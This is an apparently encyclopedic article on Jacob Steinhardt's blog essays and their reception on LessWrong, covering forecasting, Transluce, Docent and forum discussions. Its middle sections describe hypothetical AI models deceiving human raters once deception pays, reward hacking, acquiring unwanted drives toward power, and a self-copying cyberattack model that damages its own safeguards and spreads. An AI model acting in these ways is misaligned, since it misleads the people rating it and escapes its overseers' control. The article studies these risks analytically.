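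One reader objected that biologists already knew a lot about humans when they studied bacteria, but nobody has seen the AI systems in question. Aliens who knew only *E. coli* might conclude that intelligent life reproduces by splitting in two. Steinhardt accepted that measurements would be unreliable once a deceptive AI was much smarter than people. His plan was to avoid training such an AI, so it works only if the tools are ready first.

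### Emergent deception and optimisation

In February 2023, Steinhardt tried to predict particular emergent abilities in *Emergent Deception and Emergent Optimization*, using two principles. The first is that an ability that would reduce a model's training loss (its error on the training task) will probably appear eventually, even if current models show little sign of it. The second is that complex strategies replace simple ones as models grow and learn from more and better data. For instance, reasoning step by step makes small models less accurate and large ones more accurate.

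Steinhardt applied these principles to models that learn from human ratings. He defined deception as misleading the rater instead of doing the task because this earns an equal or better reward, whether or not the model intends to mislead. Exploiting a rater's blind spots is more complex than answering honestly and takes a lot of information about people. More ratings and longer conversations supply that information, and internet access provides new ways to use it. A model rewarded for agreeing with a rater and for citing outside evidence might create fake forum accounts, post the answer the rater wants to hear, and link to it.

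He also explained why such behaviour could appear suddenly. Suppose raters give a good honest answer 6 out of 7, an undetected deception 6.5, and a detected one 1. If a deception succeeds with probability p, it pays when

6.5p + 1(1 − p) > 6

which means p must exceed 10/11, or about 91%. A model that would succeed 90% of the time stays honest, and one that would succeed 92% of the time always deceives. Steinhardt expected a smoother change in practice, because some questions are easier to deceive people about than others. The threshold also depends on how well honesty pays. If the task is so hard that an honest attempt earns only 4, deception pays at a success rate of just 55%.

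Steinhardt used "optimisation" to mean choosing among many possible courses of action for their long-term consequences. He expected even models that only predict text to learn some planning, because people write with plans in mind and often write about people who have plans. Further training on human ratings then rewards whole responses instead of single words, which encourages models to use that skill. This can lead to reward hacking, because a system that considers more options is more likely to find a bad one that scores well. For example, an assistant whose task is to make you successful and happy might gradually persuade you to want less. Steinhardt thought there was an over 50% chance that deception and optimisation would both lead to reward hacking in future models.

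Steinhardt cited some early evidence for his prediction. Perez and colleagues (2022) found that a model trained to be helpful and harmless tended to agree with the views its user seemed to hold. The tendency appeared only in models with at least 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and grew with size. Models above that size also gave less accurate answers to users who said they had less education.

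So larger models could mislead people in ways that smaller ones did not. But this does not show that human ratings caused the flattery, a claim central to Steinhardt's argument. He first wrote that the flattery also appeared in models not trained on human ratings, though he later questioned that reading of the results. He also did not count flattery as stark deception, the kind his 91% threshold applies to.

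### Control, drives and catastrophe

In *Complex Systems are Hard to Control* (April 2023), Steinhardt compared neural networks to traffic, ecosystems and financial markets, whose many parts adapt to one another. When a city builds highways to relieve congestion, for example, the new roads may attract enough drivers to make it worse. Engineers usually rely on dependable parts, separate modules and backups, but Steinhardt thought these methods were not enough for a system that adapts to attempts to control it.

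Steinhardt recommended starting training with high-quality oversight rather than improving it gradually, because a model that learns to fool careless raters can keep getting better at it as the raters become more careful. Under the ratings in his earlier example, a model would be rewarded for deception from the start if raters initially caught only 5% of deceptive answers.

A commenter objected that most of the examples covered a single attempt at control, although people can learn from repeated attempts. Steinhardt had disclosed that GPT-4 wrote several of the arguments, and the commenter took this as evidence that such systems are fairly easy to control. The point about repeated attempts is a good one for failures that people notice and survive, but they may not notice deception or survive a catastrophe.

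In *Intrinsic Drives and Extrinsic Misuse* (October 2023), Steinhardt argued that misuse of AI makes people more likely to lose control of it. His main concept was the unwanted drive, a consistent pattern of behaviour that pushes towards an outcome nobody wanted. For example, a chatbot has an unwanted drive if it keeps trying to convince a doubtful user of a fact it invented, whereas inventing the fact is only unwanted behaviour. Drives can come from reward hacking, or from skills that were useful in training and persist where they are not wanted, just as well-fed cats still hunt.

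Power and resources help with almost any goal, so a drive without limits could lead a capable system to seek both. Steinhardt expected training to limit most drives, because one that took over a model's behaviour would usually reduce its reward. But training might not limit drives that are nearly always useful during it. People who misuse AI add to the danger by giving it more aggressive goals and taking fewer precautions.

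The following month, he described four possible catastrophes in *GPT-2030 and Catastrophic Drives*, involving the hypothetical 2030 model from his forecasts with human-level planning added. In one, a model seizes computers to gather more information. In the others, business competition makes AI systems ruthless, a cyberattack gets out of control, and terrorists engineer a virus.

The cyberattack begins when a government uses a model against a single large target. The model runs copies of itself on the computers it breaks into and makes smaller versions for weaker machines, so training it for the attack has given it drives to copy itself and acquire computing power. Safeguards keep most copies on the target, but making the smaller versions damages the safeguards in some of them. Those copies spread to any machine they can reach and soon outnumber the rest. They infect a large share of the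 world's computers and phones, and they keep finding new weaknesses, so every attempt to rebuild fails.

For each scenario, Steinhardt estimated a 3% to 20% chance that something like it was possible, not that it would happen. Two systems engineers he consulted thought that running a large model across hijacked consumer machines would be very difficult and about 1,000 times less efficient than using specialised chips. Smaller versions would be easier to run but probably worse at finding new weaknesses. Steinhardt still ranked the cyberattack and business competition as the most plausible of the four scenarios. Looking into the details of hacking and bioweapons had moderately lowered his estimate of the chance of catastrophe.

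### A guest post against a pause

In October 2023, shortly before the posts on drives and catastrophe, Steinhardt published Belrose's *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*. He said he did not necessarily agree with all of it but thought it was a good example of independent thinking.

Belrose argued mainly that researchers make AI safe by testing systems, finding faults and correcting them. A pause would leave them with models no more powerful than GPT-4, while chips kept improving. At the rate she cited, computing power per dollar doubles every 2.5 years, so it would be 16 times greater after ten years. When the pause ended, developers could use all the added computing power at once, and AI might advance too suddenly for anyone to correct its faults. She also thought a worldwide pause was unlikely, and that the global authority needed to enforce one could become a permanent tyranny.

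Belrose was more optimistic than Steinhardt about deceptive alignment. She argued that training would almost certainly weaken a secret plot, because it adjusts every connection in a network and plotting does not help a model earn good ratings. In Steinhardt's thought experiment, though, the deceptive system already gets perfect ratings, so the ratings would not lead training to change it. Belrose answered that training favours the simplest solution that works well. Steinhardt agreed that the outcome depends on which solutions training favours, but he thought nobody knew enough about this to be confident.

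### From arguments to tools

A year later, Steinhardt helped found Transluce to build the kind of tools he had been asking for. In an October 2024 letter, the founders introduced it as an independent research lab that makes open technology for understanding AI systems and steering them in the public interest. Transluce's funding page lists Steinhardt as chief executive and co-founder Sarah Schwettmann as chief scientist.

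One of Transluce's early tools displays the activity of a model's individual neurons. A reader of Transluce's letter had asked Llama, Meta's openly available model, how many r's are in "berry", and it answered zero. The reader used the tool to examine the active neurons and corrected the mistake. This kind of inspection requires access to a model's internal workings, which many companies keep private. In another comment on the letter, a reader wrote that the public will game any metric it is given.

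In March 2025 Steinhardt announced Docent, a Transluce tool for analysing transcripts, the records of what an AI agent did during a task. Transcripts can be very long, and without such a tool people have to read them to find out why an agent succeeded or failed. Steinhardt says this is part of the reason the evaluation organisation METR often spends person-months on a single set of tests.

He explained the wider purpose of such tools in "Building Technology to Drive AI Governance", which he had published by February 2026. He argued that technology has repeatedly made governance possible by measuring a problem or by making good behaviour cheaper. For example, oil and gas companies leaked huge amounts of methane until infrared imaging made the leaks visible from space. The EU then required satellite-verified standards for fossil fuel imports, and operators now repair major leaks within days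 of detection. His main example of lower costs was wind and solar power, which became cheap enough for companies to choose without pressure.

For AI, Steinhardt wanted public measurements of faults such as flattery and deception, so that companies would compete to reduce them. Regulators also need standard tests. The EU's AI Act already requires developers to evaluate their most advanced models, but largely lets them decide how. Docent is meant to make thorough evaluation cheaper. Other technology could let outsiders inspect a model without being able to copy it, so that a company could be open and still protect its secrets.

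He praised METR's estimate of how long a task AI agents can complete, which had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. He thought that if this continued, agents might manage month-long tasks "within a few years". The pace has since quickened, so they may get there sooner. These estimates take a lot of work, partly because METR also has to time people on the same tasks.

Steinhardt thought that technically skilled people could do more good by building such technology than by working only on safety inside AI companies or moving into policy. Safety teams depend on their company's leaders, who face commercial pressure and competition. Technical people who move into policy give up their main advantage and compete with experienced political operators in a crowded field. He saw technical gaps as a serious obstacle to regulation, since voters and politicians already wanted to regulate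 AI.

His examples support a weaker conclusion, that measurement makes regulation possible but does not ensure it. Scientists have measured atmospheric carbon dioxide continuously since 1958, yet global emissions kept rising for decades. The methane satellites mattered because the EU was willing to act on their data.

AI also differs from methane in a way that Steinhardt's earlier posts help to explain. A gas leak doesn't change when a satellite passes over it, but a deceptive model could behave well in tests and badly in use. One reader of the governance post pointed out that asking the model to explain itself may not help, because the explanation is only more generated text. Public scores for good behaviour could therefore reward the models that are best at passing tests, unless evaluators can also check what happens inside the models.

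## How did the posts reach LessWrong and the Alignment Forum?

LessWrong is a forum about reasoning and AI, run by a non-profit funded by donations. The same team runs the Alignment Forum, a smaller site for research on making advanced AI systems do what people want. Everything on the Alignment Forum also appears on LessWrong, so a post can have readers and comments on both.

At first, Steinhardt posted on LessWrong himself. Another researcher later republished two of his old posts on the Alignment Forum, and since 2021 software seems to have copied most new posts from the blog.

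### Early posts and the Value Learning sequence

Steinhardt began posting on LessWrong in 2010, eleven years before the earliest known post on Bounded Regret. Versions of his essays on Bayesian and frequentist statistics appeared on LessWrong, where Yudkowsky argued with him in the comments.

In November 2018 Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, republished Steinhardt's "Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification" and its follow-up with Evans. Both posts became part of Value Learning, a sequence on the Alignment Forum about whether an AI could work out what people value by watching them.

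Earlier posts in the sequence had argued that the AI could not do this without assumptions about the mistakes people make. In an introductory note, Shah pointed out that such assumptions would be incomplete, and Steinhardt's posts then explained the problems a mis-specified model causes.

Republication brought the first post new readers for years. One commenter cited a paper of their own from September 2021 and argued that too little data can cause similar failures even when the model is well specified. Another objected to an example in which margarine consumption predicts the divorce rate without causing divorce. The reader wrote that this correlation is a coincidence, so there is no reason to expect it to predict future divorces. The reader was right about the example. Ice cream sales and drownings would have worked better because hot weather raises both, so the correlation lasts.

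### Automatic copies

LessWrong can import posts through RSS, a standard format websites use to list new posts for other software to read. Answering the question *can i automatically cross post to lw via rss*, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, offered to set this up for anyone who asked. Users could not switch it on themselves because some might abuse it. The import can cover a whole blog or only posts with a certain tag.

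Steinhardt's posts arrived in much the same way. When the mathematics in one of his 2022 posts did not display properly, Habryka explained that the site was "importing your post directly as HTML", the code that web pages are written in.

The posting times also suggest automatic copying. Of 20 posts by jsteinhardt from April 2022 to March 2025, 18 link to Bounded Regret, and 17 of those went up at an exact ten-minute mark, such as 11:40 pm. The exception, the March 2025 announcement of Docent, had a cross-posting fault that Habryka fixed. If the minutes were random, about two of the 18 would have gone up at such a mark. The two posts that do not link to the blog went up at 10:36 and 11:55.

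Steinhardt's blog used a dollar sign to mark the start and end of a formula. LessWrong's importer did not accept this, because dollar signs also appear in prices. In "one chip costs $5 and another costs $10", the text between the two dollar signs would turn into a formula. Habryka converted the formulas himself and later wrote a short script, which he still had to run by hand for each post.

Corrections did not carry over reliably either. After Steinhardt removed a link from one post on his blog, a reader noticed it was still in the LessWrong copy. Steinhardt wrote in another comment that he would either leave it to the moderators to keep the copies up to date or accept that some errors would remain. So the blog is the safer version to cite.

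In August 2023, Steinhardt commented on "AI Forecasting: Two Years In" to ask the moderators for a link back to Bounded Regret, saying that nothing showed the post was a copy. Habryka replied that the header already contained a link, but he turned the post into a link post, which displays the original address more clearly. He added that authors differ in how noticeable they want the link to be.

Steinhardt still could not see the header link on his phone. Habryka found that the mobile site hid it. He thought this was probably a bug but was unsure how urgent it was. All 18 Bounded Regret posts in the list, including those from 2022, now show the blog's address.

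### What readers responded to

LessWrong members vote posts up or down, and votes from members with more points count for more. The table gives the scores of some of the 18 posts.

| Post | Date | Points | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| What will GPT-2030 look like? | June 2023 | 185 | 43 |
| AI Forecasting: One Year In | July 2022 | 132 | 12 |
| Early 2022 Paper Round-up | April 2022 | 80 | 4 |
| AI Forecasting: Two Years In | August 2023 | 72 | 15 |
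| Emergent Deception and Emergent Optimization | February 2023 | 64 | 0 |
| Intrinsic Drives and Extrinsic Misuse | October 2023 | 40 | 0 |
| Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023 | July 2022 | 36 | 20 |
| Early 2022 Paper Round-up (Part 2) | April 2022 | 10 | 0 |

The median score was about 49 points, and six posts had no comments. Readers mostly discussed the forecasts. Four posts that predicted AI progress or scored earlier predictions received 90 of the 125 comments. The four posts from 2023 on deception, control, drives and catastrophe received ten in total.

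The scores roughly measure how much active members liked a post, not how many people read it or whether it was right. A score of 50 could come from 50 weak votes or ten strong ones, and people who read the original on the blog could not vote there. Timing and luck also affect scores. The two halves of the paper round-up had the same format and appeared a week apart, yet one got eight times as many points as the other.

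Some of the comments on the forecasts were useful. In August 2023 a reader of "AI Forecasting: Two Years In" pointed to a new score of 84.3% on MATH, from a version of GPT-4 that could run code. Dan Hendrycks, who led the work on the benchmark, replied that such results did not count. Many of the contest problems have a whole number below 1,000 as their answer, so a short program can try every possibility. Steinhardt could not find a rule excluding such results in the text of the Metaculus question. Hendrycks pointed to a comment from early 2022 on a different Metaculus question about MATH, and accepted that Steinhardt's question might not include the rule. Forecasters on the two questions may therefore have been predicting different things.

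Steinhardt has shared far fewer posts since 2023. At least 11 posts from the blog appeared on LessWrong in 2022, including the *More Is Different for AI* series, and ten in 2023. Only four appeared from January 2024 to February 2026. Two of these introduced Transluce and its tool Docent, so his work at Transluce is a likely reason for the decline. However, the gap began in December 2023, ten months before Transluce's public launch.

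### Arguments in the comments

The *More Is Different for AI* series got more help from the moderators than most of the copied posts did. A moderator linked the parts to each other, collected them into a sequence, and chose the opening post as recommended reading because it explained a central disagreement in accessible terms.

Some readers questioned the series' division between Engineering and Philosophy. One pointed out that all of Steinhardt's evidence for sudden changes in AI came from the engineering side, and asked whether the philosophical approach had ever produced better predictions. Steinhardt replied that he had not meant to call either approach superior, but he did not give any examples of such predictions.

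A longer exchange was about grokking, in which small networks memorise their training problems and only much later learn to solve new ones. Steinhardt said he was very interested in any model that could explain it. A commenter suggested that it happens when training minimises the error on the training problems plus a small penalty for complexity.

Suppose the error starts at 4, and memorising the answers removes it but adds a penalty of 0.5. A general rule also removes the error, but adds a penalty of only 0.1. Training finds a memorised solution first because there are many more of them, and reaching one cuts the total from 4 to 0.5. After that, only the penalty is left to reduce. The network drifts among memorised solutions until it reaches the general rule, and its accuracy on new problems jumps.

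Steinhardt objected that longer training normally leads to more complex solutions, not simpler ones. The commenter answered that the penalty prevents this, because extra complexity would increase the penalty without reducing the error. Steinhardt then compared the idea to double descent, in which errors on new data rise and then fall again as a model's capacity grows. Weakening the penalty would test the commenter's explanation, since it should delay or prevent the jump.

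Steinhardt also argued with Habryka about whether people could find safe plans for AI if such plans were very rare. Commenting as jsteinhardt, he wrote that if people can tell good plans from bad, it makes little difference whether one plan in a hundred is good or one in ten billion. He reasoned that finding a good plan takes about 7 bits of information in the first case and 33 in the second, where a bit is the answer to one perfectly chosen yes-or-no question.

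Habryka asked what would happen if judging a single plan took ten hours of thought. He estimated that if one plan in 100 million were good, finding one would take about 100,000 years. At one in ten billion, it would take about 11 million years. Steinhardt answered that people can also rank bad plans against each other, and that a neural network can learn from those rankings where to look next. If each ten-hour comparison halved the number of candidates, 33 comparisons, or 330 hours, would be enough.

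Which figure is closer depends on whether people can learn anything from a bad plan about where the good ones are. Habryka's counterexample was reversing a hash function, a calculation that scrambles its input so thoroughly that you learn nothing about the right guess from a wrong one. Steinhardt thought most problems in machine learning were easier than that. Habryka agreed that rankings would help, but doubted they would supply 33 bits in a reasonable time. Another commenter added that the judges would make mistakes. If they wrongly approve one bad plan in a million, nearly all approved plans are good when one plan in a hundred is good, but when only one in ten billion is good, they approve about 10,000 bad plans for every good one. Steinhardt replied that people can check their answers in several ways, but the commenter doubted that the checks would be independent.

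In the comments, Steinhardt also put the chance that efforts to make AI safe would succeed at about 85%, mostly because he expected people to try most of the things anyone could think of. In another comment, he estimated a 25% chance of existential catastrophe if AI developed within ten years, which was higher than his estimate without that condition. Shah estimated 20% for the same case.

Steinhardt replied to many comments on his own posts but read almost none of LessWrong's other writing on AI. He said there was too much of it and that most posts did not cite earlier work, so he could not quickly tell whether they contained anything new. A moderator was interested in trying a format closer to an academic paper but worried that it might constrain authors without improving their posts.

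### Readers elsewhere

The blog also had readers outside these forums. Yannic Kilcher, whose YouTube channel explains machine learning research, interviewed Steinhardt about *More Is Different for AI*. A participant in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament cited the results in "AI Forecasting: One Year In" as a warning not to underestimate future progress, though Steinhardt did not report how much the post changed the participant's predictions.

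Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, linked to several of the forecasting posts. The page *Jacob Steinhardt* in an index of that blog lists six mentions of him between November 2021 and March 2024. Four were about the Hypermind contest and its results, one was about his group's work on forecasting with language models, and one was about his criticism of a newspaper article. None was about his essays on deception or loss of control, so his forecasts were the better-known part of his work there too.

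"Building Technology to Drive AI Governance" was also posted on a third forum, the EA Forum, for people interested in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. The post appeared on LessWrong at 18:30 UTC on 18 February 2026, again at an exact ten-minute mark and with a link to the blog. Steinhardt's account posted it on the EA Forum at 22:35 without listing it as a link to the blog, which suggests that he put it there himself. Within days it had 59 points and four comments on LessWrong, and 14 points and two comments on the EA Forum. One of those two comments was an automatic summary from the forum's team.
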